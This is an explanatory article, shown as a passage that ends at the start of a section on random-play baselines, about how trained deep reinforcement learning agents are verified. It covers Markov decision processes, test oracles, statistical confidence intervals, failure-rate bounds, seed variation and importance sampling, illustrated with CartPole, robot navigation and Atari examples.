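# Verifying a trained deep reinforcement learning agent: random-agent baselines, inspection, testing and proof

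## What a trained agent is and what it means to verify one

Reinforcement learning produces a decision-making program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives numerical rewards. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in later attempts. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games, steer robots and drive simulated cars. Once training ends, someone has to decide whether the agent is good enough to use. Verifying a trained agent, in the widest sense, means finding grounds for that decision.

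Software engineers use "verification" more narrowly, to mean showing that a system satisfies its specification, a written statement of what the system must do. Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) adopted that definition in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA memorandum, but judged it almost impossible to write a formal specification for a learning program. This is not very surprising, since people tend to use machine learning where the desired behaviour is too complicated to write out by hand. Nine years later the tools are much better, but Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, still name the lack of rigorous guarantees as a major barrier to deployment.

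### The decision process, the policy and the return

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. CartPole, a small standard benchmark, illustrates the symbols. A hinge joins a pole to a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent must push the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The rules below come from the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page.

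- $S$ is the set of states. A CartPole state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05.
- $A$ is the set of actions, here a push to the left or a push to the right, always with the same force.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. CartPole's physics is deterministic, so one next state has probability 1 and chance enters only through the start.
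- $R$ is the reward, one point for every step.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

An episode, meaning one run from start to end, stops when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The highest possible score is therefore 500.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. CartPole satisfies this assumption because its state includes velocities, which a single photograph of the cart would not show. Many agents observe only part of the state. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) studies a wheeled robot that receives seven laser distance readings plus the direction and distance of its target. The robot has no map, so two different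 places can produce identical readings.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. For CartPole it can be a network with four inputs and two outputs. The return is the total reward from some step $t$ onwards, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The usual measure of a policy is its expected return from the start of an episode, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G_0]$, and an optimal policy $\pi^*$ maximises $J$. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the return finite when a task never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner.

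Discounting can also hide large differences in performance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a CartPole episode that lasts all 500 steps has a discounted return of about 99.3, and one in which the pole falls after 250 steps has about 91.9. Their undiscounted returns are 500 and 250. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) advises reporting the undiscounted return when the discount is only part of the training algorithm.

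Training starts with random network weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and changes them a little at a time, using rewards rather than examples of correct actions. In policy-gradient algorithms, which *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) analyses, each update moves the weights $\theta$ a small distance in the direction that increases the average return most steeply: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The algorithm estimates that direction from sampled episodes, and the updates make actions more probable when high reward followed them. Value-based algorithms train the network to predict $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after action $a$ in state $s$. They move each prediction towards the reward just received plus the discounted highest prediction for the next state, and the policy then takes the action with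 the highest prediction. Actor-critic algorithms train one network to predict return and another to choose actions.

After training, the developers can freeze the weights or let the agent go on learning in use. Van Wesel and Goodloe point out that verification depends heavily on this choice. A frozen agent that acts deterministically gives the same output for the same input, so earlier checks remain valid, whereas each update to a learning agent can invalidate them all. A result about one agent also does not carry over to the algorithm that produced it. Patterson and colleagues compare the algorithm to a subspecies of rat and the agent to an individual rat. Two runs of the same algorithm from different random weights can produce agents of quite different ability.

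### A test without an answer key

An image classifier is easy to test. Someone labels a few thousand photographs, keeps some of them out of training, and counts how many of those the classifier gets right. The photographs stay the same whatever the classifier answers.

An agent has no such labels. When the pole leans slightly to the right, a push to the right is probably sensible, but a push to the left may do no harm if good pushes follow it, and many different sequences of 500 pushes earn the full 500 points. The highest possible score is usually unknown too. CartPole has a known maximum only because of its step limit. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi et al., 2026) notes that in the complex environments where people mostly apply these methods, the highest achievable return is either unknown or mathematically out of reach. The paper's agent for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, averaged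 about 3,162 points, and nobody can tell from Hopper's rules whether a perfect policy would score 3,300 or 6,000.

The agent's actions also determine which states it encounters. A CartPole agent that keeps the pole near upright almost never faces a ten-degree tilt, while a clumsier agent faces one in most episodes. Even if two agents start in the same state, they soon encounter different ones, so a fixed set of held-out states would not be representative of what either agent faces. Patterson and colleagues remark that familiar ideas such as the split between training and test data are "either different or non-existent" in reinforcement learning.

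Software testers have a name for the missing answer key. A test oracle is a rule that decides whether a run counts as a pass or a failure, and the oracle problem, as *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines it, arises where checking the result of a test is extremely difficult or impossible. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the pieces into symbols. A test case is a pair $x = (s_0, \text{key})$: a starting state, and a number that fixes all the simulator's random choices so that the run comes out the same every time. Running policy $\pi$ from $x$ yields a trajectory, the full record of states, actions and rewards. The oracle is then

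$$O(x, \pi) = TC(\text{exec}(x, \pi)) \in \{0, 1\},$$

where $TC$ is the failure criterion, with 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure.

The difficult part is $TC$. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni et al., 2026) gives the example of a spacecraft that starts its landing high up with little fuel, and an oracle that checks whether it lands without crashing or running out of fuel. That rule is easy to write, but checking whether the spacecraft landed as well as possible from that starting point would require knowing the best possible landing, which nobody does.

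Even breaking the crash rule doesn't always show a fault in the agent, because from some starting states every policy crashes. Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, call these "bad states" and design their test cases to avoid them.

### Four meanings of "accurate"

Someone who calls an agent accurate can mean any of these:

1. It earns a high average return. $J(\pi)$ is large, or clears some threshold (the Farama page lists 475 for CartPole).
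2. Its return is near-optimal. $J(\pi)$ is close to $J(\pi^*)$, the best that any policy could achieve.
3. It obeys stated requirements, such as "never drive into an obstacle when another direction is free".
4. It does what the designer wanted, including whatever the designer never wrote down.

An agent can have one of these virtues without the others. The robot experiment by Amir and colleagues is the clearest example of high scores without obedience. They trained policies with three different algorithms and kept 780 that had each reached the target in at least 96% of training attempts. They then set six requirements. Three forbade moving forward into an obstacle straight ahead, slightly left or slightly right when another direction was free, and three forbade turning endlessly on the spot. A verifier, a program that searches mathematically for violations, found that 752 of the 780 policies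 broke at least one collision requirement and 778 broke at least one of the six.

That left two. A violation means that some sensor reading within the stated range triggers the forbidden behaviour, however rarely the robot would meet that reading. The high success rates suggest that it seldom met one in the training arenas. Still, the researchers reproduced collisions and loops on a physical robot, so the violations were not artefacts of the mathematics. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same pattern on two navigation tasks, with more than 250 agents trained on each. Average success was above 90%, but formal analysis found inputs on which seemingly safe agents failed.

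CartPole is a smaller example. The agent that He and colleagues tested averaged 495.7 points out of 500 and kept the pole up in 97 of 100 episodes, but a two-hour automated search for bad starting states still found about 77 failures.

An agent can satisfy its requirements without earning a near-optimal return. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to reach a hilltop and loses a point per step, He and colleagues required only that the car arrive within 200 steps. Their agent did so in 99 of 100 episodes. Yet when they searched for starts from which a second agent would arrive sooner, they found about 3,750. A lead of a single step was enough to count, so this number doesn't measure how much the agent could improve. In an extreme case, a robot that only spins on the spot would satisfy every collision requirement but never arrive anywhere. The loop requirements in the robot study rule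 out such spinning but still allow overly cautious policies. Of the two policies that passed all six requirements, one needed the obstacle to be twice as far away as the other did before it would move forward.

What the designer wanted is harder to establish, because the reward and the requirements are both attempts to write it down. Gross and colleagues describe a lander that hits the ground at high speed because its reward puts too much weight on landing fast. Such an agent could wreck the craft and still be optimal under its reward, because the reward itself is at fault.

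Requirements can fail in the same way. Van Wesel and Goodloe observe that making the requirement that an agent "should not behave erratically" more precise may let other unwanted behaviour through. In their example of an automatic gearbox controller, "should not shift too quickly" becomes a minimum number of time steps between shifts, which someone has to choose. A controller that shifts up and down for an hour, waiting exactly that long between shifts, would satisfy this requirement.

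### Small errors over long episodes

A classifier that labels 99.9% of photographs correctly is excellent by most standards. Suppose an agent is equally reliable at each step: it has a 0.1% chance of making a fatal mistake, and the steps are independent. The chance of getting through 500 steps is $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$, so the chance of failure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 0.39.$$

About 39% of episodes end badly. In CartPole such an agent would average roughly 394 points, and anyone who watched a single episode would more likely than not see a perfect one. Longer tasks are less forgiving:

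| Chance of a fatal mistake per step | Failure over 500 steps | Failure over 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.002% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Independence is a strong assumption, and real agents violate it in both directions. When the policy and the environment are both deterministic, the starting state determines the whole episode. The CartPole agent's three failures in a hundred are then best read as the share of starting states from which it fails. A mistake can also repeat itself. After turning left and then right, the robot in the navigation study gets the same sensor reading as before, so it repeats the two turns forever. In the other direction, many mistakes are not fatal, and a good policy recovers from them.

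Marzari and colleagues worry about mistakes too small to notice individually. Each may move the agent into a slightly less familiar state, where the next mistake is more likely, and a policy that withstands small disturbances at every step can still end in a safety violation after a long run. The table leaves this out because it holds the chance of a mistake constant.

### Measuring, testing and proving

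One requirement in the gearbox example is that the controller must not shift down when it is already in first gear. There are three quite different ways to check this.

Measuring means running the agent under ordinary conditions and counting how often it does something, such as the share of a thousand simulated drives in which the controller attempts the illegal shift. This share is an estimate, subject to sampling error, and it applies to drives like those in the sample.

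Testing means choosing or searching for drives that are likely to provoke the shift. One drive that does so proves that the controller breaks the rule, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it follows the rule. Van Wesel and Goodloe quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

Proving treats the network as a mathematical function and covers a whole range of inputs at once. In the form that Amir and colleagues use, the verifier receives the network $N$, a condition $P$ on the inputs (first gear, any speed, any engine speed) and a condition $Q$ that describes the violation (the output is "shift down"). It then looks for an input $x$ with

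$$P(x) \wedge Q(N(x)).$$

If the verifier finds an input that breaks the rule, that input is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds for every input in the range, including those nobody has simulated. The proof can require an impractical amount of computation as networks grow, and it covers only the property someone wrote down.

The first-gear rule concerns one decision at a time. Another gearbox requirement, that the controller never drive the engine above 6,000 revolutions per minute, depends on what the car does after the shift, so proving it requires a model of the car as well as the network. Van Wesel and Goodloe made this distinction in 2017, arguing that without a model of the environment, any action might lead to any state, so nobody can verify a claim about the result of a sequence of actions.

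Marzari and colleagues divide current methods in much the same way, into step-wise methods, which check single decisions and leave out the environment, and multi-step methods, which check the closed loop in which each action affects the next observation. Their survey lists more than a dozen formal methods for learned systems, whereas the NASA memorandum could cite only a handful. The step-wise methods are the most mature. The multi-step methods do not yet have standard benchmarks, which Marzari and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of modelling the environment's dynamics, its uncertainty and requirements that extend over time.

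## Measuring scores and failure rates by running the agent

The most common check on a trained agent is to run it many times and average the results. Developers freeze the network and switch off exploration, the random actions that many training algorithms add so that the agent tries new things. They then choose how to sample starting states, run $n$ episodes, and record the returns $X_1, \dots, X_n$. The average $\bar{X}$ estimates the agent's expected return $J(\pi)$.

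Details of the set-up can change the result considerably. For example, when a policy outputs probabilities, the agent can either draw its action at random from them or always take the most likely one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated racing driver and found that always taking the most likely action roughly halved its failure rate. A measurement therefore has to use the same rule the agent will use in deployment.

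The scores recorded during training can misrepresent the agent's ability. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) compared the training curve with separate evaluation episodes run throughout training on several benchmarks. The curve mostly lay outside the 95% confidence interval of the separate evaluation. Exploration distorts the curve, each point on it rests on few episodes, and the network keeps changing while the scores are collected. On two benchmarks, the curve also peaked at a different time from the agent's real performance, so choosing the agent at the curve's peak would have meant choosing a noticeably worse one. The curve was good enough in a few cases, but the researchers had to search for them.

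### How precise is the average?

If the returns vary a lot from episode to episode, the average of a few of them is a poor estimate. The standard error measures how poor:

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(X_i - \bar{X})^2,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual returns. The usual 95% confidence interval is $\bar{X} \pm 1.96 \times SE$.

Gros and colleagues report an average return of 3,247.4 over 2,000 episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,146.3, for an agent that controls Half Cheetah, a two-dimensional simulated robot rewarded mostly for moving forward quickly. The standard error is $1146.3/\sqrt{2000} \approx 25.6$, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3,197 to 3,298. With only 20 episodes and the same spread, it would run from about 2,711 to 3,784, using a multiplier of 2.09 instead of 1.96. Because of the square root,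 halving the width takes four times as many episodes.

The "95%" means that if someone repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh episodes, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true expected return. The interval estimates the average return, not the return of a single episode. This agent's episodes typically differ from the average by about a thousand points, and 0.9% of them ended with a negative return.

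The formula also relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples, and it can be wrong when very large returns occur very rarely. If the return has no known limits, no method can guarantee the stated confidence, as Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. If it does have limits, they recommend an interval based on the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, a bound on how far a sample's distribution can stray from the true one. This interval can be much wider. On the Atari game Breakout, where returns lie between 0 and 864, Gros and colleagues ran an agent for 10,000 episodes and got an average of 25.8. The usual formula would put the expected return between about 25.5 and 26.1, but the guaranteed interval runs from 24.8 to 37.5. Its upper end is the average that would result if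 the lowest-scoring 1.4% of episodes had scored 864 instead, a possibility the guarantee has to cover even though few people who had watched the agent would take it seriously.

### One agent or one algorithm

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula for the standard error, but its $X_i$ are the final scores of separate training runs, each with its own training seed. It calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote", which is fair if the claim is about an algorithm. One trained network has only one training seed, so for a claim about that network, the $X_i$ should be the scores of individual episodes.

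A trained network's score varies from episode to episode because its starting situations, the environment's random events and sometimes its own actions differ. Training with the same algorithm but a different seed also produces a different network. People often confuse these two kinds of variation. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) proposed separate measures for them in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

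*GzDRL* (2026) nearly isolates the effect of the training seed. It trained agents on a hovering task in the Gazebo robot simulator, with everything except that seed held fixed, and scored each saved network on the same 20 episodes. The learning curves of five runs with the same seed coincided, while those of five runs with different seeds spread widely. Since the test episodes never changed, the spread must have come from training.

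Someone who wants to deploy a particular agent should care about the variation between that agent's episodes. Suppose a team trains five networks and runs each for 100 episodes. It has 100 observations of each network and five of the training algorithm, but the 500 episodes can't be treated as 500 independent observations of either. The other four networks don't affect the reliability of the one the team deploys. Variation between training seeds matters if the team plans to retrain later, because the new network will be another random result of the same algorithm.

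When a team picks the best of several networks by average score, the winner's score tends to be too high. If ten networks were all exactly as good as the Half Cheetah agent and each was measured over 2,000 episodes, the highest of the ten averages would be expected to exceed the true value by about 39 points through luck alone. The bias grows with fewer episodes and more candidates. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) warn about this effect in *Let's Play Again* and list running the winner again among the remedies. The new score is unbiased if it is computed from only the new episodes.

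Their main experiment measured how much a single agent's scores vary from game to game. They trained three standard algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every trained agent play 100 games. For one algorithm on Breakout, the scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level, although the summary "209.3 ± 3.2" (average and standard error) looks very precise. On Q\*bert, the scores of single agents trained with another algorithm fell into two separate clusters, and the average, 2,425, was one of the least common results. The researchers did not use the random repetition of actions that is often added to make Atari games less predictable, so much of the variation presumably came from the agents' own random choices.

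Clary and colleagues conclude that researchers should publish the whole distribution of scores, which is cheap, because running a finished agent costs far less than training another. If one number has to stand for the bad episodes, Chan and colleagues suggest the conditional value at risk:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \text{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right],$$

where $\text{VaR}_\alpha$ is the return that a share $\alpha$ of episodes fall at or below. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is roughly the average return over the worst 5% of episodes. Two agents with equal averages can differ enormously on it.

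### Seeds and the comparison of algorithms

Researchers were slow to recognise how much the random seed can affect results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained ten agents on Half Cheetah with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the agents into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curve. The two curves differed significantly in a standard statistical test ($t = -9.09$, $p = 0.0016$), even though the groups differed only in their seeds. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own paper.

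The experiment reports only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so it shows that identical set-ups can look different but not how often they do. *GEP-PG* (2018) comes closer to measuring how often this happens, though for larger groups. It trained 40 agents with one algorithm on each of two tasks and drew 1,000 random sets of 20 for comparison. Depending on the statistical test, between 0% and about 5% of the comparisons came out as "different", which is roughly the error rate such tests are supposed to have.

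The largest study of the problem is *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), by Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and scored every run by its average return over 100 episodes after training. They then drew small subsets of the runs to see what a researcher with only three or ten would have concluded. Researchers usually summarised results on this benchmark by the median normalised score across games, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human's score. That median became stable only with 50 to 100 runs, but most published papers had used three or five. Agarwal and colleagues found that one algorithm, DER, was probably better than another, OTR, though the published scores had implied the opposite.

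Few laboratories have the computing power for 100 runs. Even five runs on each of the 50-odd games in the full Atari benchmark take more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor, by the paper's estimate. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for statistics that work better with few runs.

The interquartile mean is the average of the pooled scores from all games and runs after discarding the lowest and highest quarters. For the eight scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 9.0, the ordinary mean is 1.64, mostly because of the 9.0. The median is 0.8, and would still be 0.8 if the three lowest scores were all 0. The interquartile mean is 0.7, the average of 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. It excludes the outlier but still uses half the data, so it varies less from sample to sample than the median does.

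Agarwal and colleagues use the bootstrap to get an interval around a statistic computed from $N$ runs. A program draws $N$ times at random from these runs, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the statistic on this sample, then repeats the whole process thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. In the stratified version, the program draws separately within each game, so that every game keeps its weight. They checked the method against 200 runs of one algorithm. With ten runs per game, the intervals contained the right value about as often as they should, but with three they were too narrow.

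Henderson and colleagues computed bootstrap confidence intervals for single tasks. On Half Cheetah, one algorithm averaged 5,037 (interval 3,664 to 6,574) and another averaged 3,888 (interval 2,288 to 5,131). The intervals overlap, so the ranking of the two algorithms is doubtful.

The interquartile mean is useful for comparing algorithms across many games, but it would be a bad way to judge whether one agent is safe, because it discards the worst quarter of the results. In the example above, the conditional value at risk at $\alpha = 0.25$ is 0.05, the average of the two lowest scores, which the interquartile mean discards.

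Even a precise ranking may not carry over to a different amount of training. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, compared seven value-based algorithms on Atari games with a budget of 100,000 interactions, about two to three hours of play, and also tested leading ones with 200 million frames. Algorithms such as C51 and IQN, which learn the whole distribution of returns, had given the best results with large budgets. With the small budget, the dueling architecture, a simpler design from 2016, had a median normalised score of 0.230, compared with 0.094 for C51 and 0.053 for IQN. Korkmaz also proves, for a simplified class of learners, that a smaller and less accurate model can outperform a larger one when data are scarce, even if it does worse with plentiful data.

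The ranking in the same table depends on the statistic used. By the mean, C51 (0.311) was slightly ahead of the dueling architecture (0.292). Korkmaz argues that researchers compared new small-budget algorithms with the wrong rivals because they had assumed rankings would carry over. One method was reported to have an 82% gain over the competitor chosen for comparison, but its gain over the plain dueling architecture was 11%. For someone who already has a trained agent, a published ranking is at most a hint about which algorithm to try next time.

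### Failure rates

To measure a failure rate, the tester averages the test oracle's verdicts (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) instead of the returns. The CartPole agent that He and colleagues tested failed in 3 of 100 episodes, so its estimated failure rate is 3%.

The usual interval works badly here. For 3 failures in 100 it runs from −0.3% to 6.3%, and a negative failure rate is impossible. The exact interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. For $k$ failures in $n$ episodes and $\delta = 0.05$ it is

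$$\left[\,B\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2};\, k,\, n-k+1\right),\; B\!\left(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2};\, k+1,\, n-k\right)\right],$$

where $B(q; a, b)$ is the point below which a Beta$(a,b)$ distribution has probability $q$. (Most statistics packages have this function.) The lower end is the failure rate at which three or more failures would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would. For the CartPole agent the interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. A hundred episodes leave the failure rate uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

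Budde and colleagues calculated how often each kind of interval contains the true value. For many failure rates, the usual interval contains it less often than its stated confidence level, while the exact interval contains it at least that often for every failure rate. The two intervals get closer as the number of observed failures grows. The Half Cheetah agent had negative returns in 18 of 2,000 episodes, which gives an interval of 0.49% to 1.31% by the usual formula and 0.53% to 1.42% by the exact one.

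At zero failures the usual formula breaks down completely. The standard deviation is 0, so the interval has no width, as if the agent could never fail. The exact calculation is short. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

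After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%. After $n$ such episodes, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is about $3.7/n$.

The rule also works in reverse, giving the number of episodes needed to support a claim. The last column of the table is for a simulator that takes one second per episode.

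| Claimed failure rate, at most | Episodes needed with no failure | Episodes needed with one failure | Time with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 35 days |

On a physical robot with one-minute episodes, testing the one-in-a-million claim would take almost six years of uninterrupted running. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company needs a failure rate below one per 100 million miles, and they say it would have to test for at least 100 million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without an accident, and 95% confidence takes about 300 million miles.

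These calculations assume independent episodes. If a deterministic agent starts a thousand times from the same state in a deterministic simulator, every episode is identical, so the tester has only one observation. If the developers retrain the network to remove a failure, the tester has to start counting episodes again from zero.

### Statistical model checking

Researchers in formal verification call this approach statistical model checking. It runs random simulations of a system, checks a property on each, and returns an estimate with a confidence interval at a stated level. It requires far less knowledge of the system than a proof does. Earlier tools for neural agents required a formal model of the environment written in a special language. Gros and colleagues' tool, PyDSMC, needs only a simulator that follows Gymnasium, the standard Python interface that CartPole and most other benchmarks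 use.

In PyDSMC, the user writes each property as a function that takes the record of one episode and returns a number. To detect a collision in a grid world, the function may only need to check whether the last reward was −1. The user then either fixes the number of episodes and receives an interval, or fixes a precision and lets the program run episodes until it reaches that precision. PyDSMC chooses the statistical method based on the kind of quantity. For failure rates, it uses the exact interval if the user has asked for a sound method. A method is sound if its interval contains the true value at least as often as stated, whatever that value is. By default, the program uses the ordinary, unsound intervals because they need fewer episodes and most people use them.

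If the program checks the interval after every episode and stops as soon as it is narrow enough, it tends to stop when the estimate happens to be extreme, because the width depends on the same data as the estimate. Budde and colleagues show that this breaks the statistical guarantee, even if every single interval is exact. With the ordinary formula, an early stretch without failures gives zero width, so the program can stop at once. In one of the Gros team's own evaluations, the program accepted its estimate of an agent's collision rate after 1,000 episodes and printed an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. By the $3/n$ rule, 1,000 episodes without a collision are still consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%.

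A safe alternative is to calculate the number of episodes beforehand. To know a failure rate to within one percentage point either way with 95% confidence, a general inequality due to Okamoto and Hoeffding requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}450$$

episodes. The exact interval needs about 9,700 in the worst case, a true failure rate of one half.

Checking several properties can reveal more than checking the return alone. The agent in that evaluation had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, and its average discounted return was a poor 0.14. It reached the goal in 49% of episodes, practically never collided, and took 112 steps on average. Gros and colleagues conclude that the agent often stands still until time runs out. The figures show that it runs out of time, but an agent that wandered in circles at a safe distance from the obstacles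 would produce much the same figures.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer episodes

Putting an upper bound on a failure rate takes fewer episodes than measuring it. The relative error of an estimated rate is about one over the square root of the number of failures seen, so getting the error down to 10% takes about 100 failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 episodes for a policy that controls Go2, a four-legged robot. At that rate, the policy fails about once every 2,800 episodes, so seeing 100 failures takes about 280,000 episodes.

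Importance sampling reduces the number of episodes needed by running the agent more often where failures are likely and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose 1% of the roads in a driving simulator are icy, and the agent crashes on one icy road in a hundred but never on a dry one. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary episodes contain about one crash. If half of the episodes take place on ice instead, the 5,000 icy episodes produce about 50 crashes. Ice is fifty times as common in this test as in the original simulator, so each crash counts for $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and the estimated failure rate is $50 \times 0.02 / 10{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000. Both methods give the same estimate on average, but the second varies less between repeated tests because it uses about 50 crashes instead of one.

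In general, the tester draws starting situations $x$ from a proposal distribution with density $q(x)$ in place of the intended density $p(x)$, and computes

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ failed. The estimate is unbiased as long as $q$ gives some probability to every situation in which failure is possible.

Finding a good $q$ is hard because it requires knowing where the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. After roughly 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing even one fall would have required more episodes than the training did, so collecting enough falls to learn from was impractical. But the researchers already had records of earlier versions of the agent, from the middle of training, which fell much more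 often. They trained a second network on these records to predict the probability of failure $f(x)$ from the starting situation $x$.

They then drew starting situations as usual, but kept each one with probability $f(x)^{\alpha}$ and gave each failure a weight proportional to $1/f(x)^{\alpha}$. If the predictor $f$ is exactly right, $\alpha = 1/2$ gives the smallest possible variance. As long as $f$ stays above zero, errors in it make the estimate less efficient but do not bias it.

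The researchers measured how many episodes each method took to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence. For the racing driver, ordinary sampling took 11,000 episodes and the guided method took 750. For the humanoid, the figures were 510,000 and 15,000. They estimated the true rates for this comparison from 5 million ordinary episodes for the driver and 20 million for the humanoid.

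The method also helps choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training, 36 never fell in the ordinary evaluation, so that evaluation could not rank those 36. Guided sampling identified a version more than three times as reliable. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice because reliability rose and fell during training.

The method relies on earlier agents failing in ways related to the final one. If the final agent has a new weakness that its predecessors lacked, the predictor may rate the dangerous situations as safe, and the method will hardly ever sample them. In the driving example, suppose the proposal makes ice a hundred times rarer than it should be. In about 99 of every 100 evaluations of 10,000 episodes, no crash occurs and the estimate is zero. In the remaining one, a single crash carries a weight of 100 and the estimate is a hundred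 times too high. The estimates are still right on average, but each one is far off. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that with limited samples their method would then often underestimate the failure rate. Their fallback is to run ordinary sampling alongside it and prefer that estimate if ordinary sampling finds several failures, which at worst doubles the computation.

Later work limits the weights directly. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a defensive mixture, in which a fixed share of the episodes comes from the ordinary distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, which allows a high-confidence bound on the failure probability. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) restrict the proposal so that the variance of the estimate is finite, which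 it otherwise may not be. They caution that finite variance alone does not make the estimate stable on a fixed budget.

These methods steer the starting situation or the environment. Some failures depend instead on an unlucky sequence of the agent's own random actions. To estimate how often these occur, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter the model's weights to make the bad sequences more common, then correct for the change. They tested the method on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion, using reference probabilities they had estimated independently.

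### The distribution behind the number

Every figure in this section, from the average return to the $3/n$ bound, holds only for the distribution of situations that the tester sampled from. Uesato and colleagues define the failure probability as an average over a stated distribution of starting conditions. For the humanoid, they took starting poses from another trained agent's episodes, excluding the first ten seconds of each episode and all episodes that ended in a fall. The rate of one fall in 110,000 episodes therefore applies only to episodes that begin in such a pose.

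A deliberate search for failures does not give a failure rate unless the tester corrects for how the search chose its starting states. The roughly 77 CartPole failures found by He and colleagues' search are therefore compatible with the 3% failure rate in ordinary episodes.

If the mix of situations changes in a known way, the tester can recalculate the failure rate. In a region where 10% of roads are icy, the invented driver's failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, although the agent is the same and the old measurement was correct. The tester can recalculate only if the original sample included some icy roads. If every test road had been dry, the agent would have completed 3 million episodes without a crash, and the tester would not have found that it crashes on one icy road in a hundred.

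## Comparing the agent with random play

A precise average return still doesn't show whether the agent has learned anything. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) tested five learning agents on the Atari game Atlantis. Four of them averaged between 17,000 and 26,000 points, while pressing buttons at random averaged 33,000. In Pong, an average of −19 was a small improvement on random play, which averaged −20.9.

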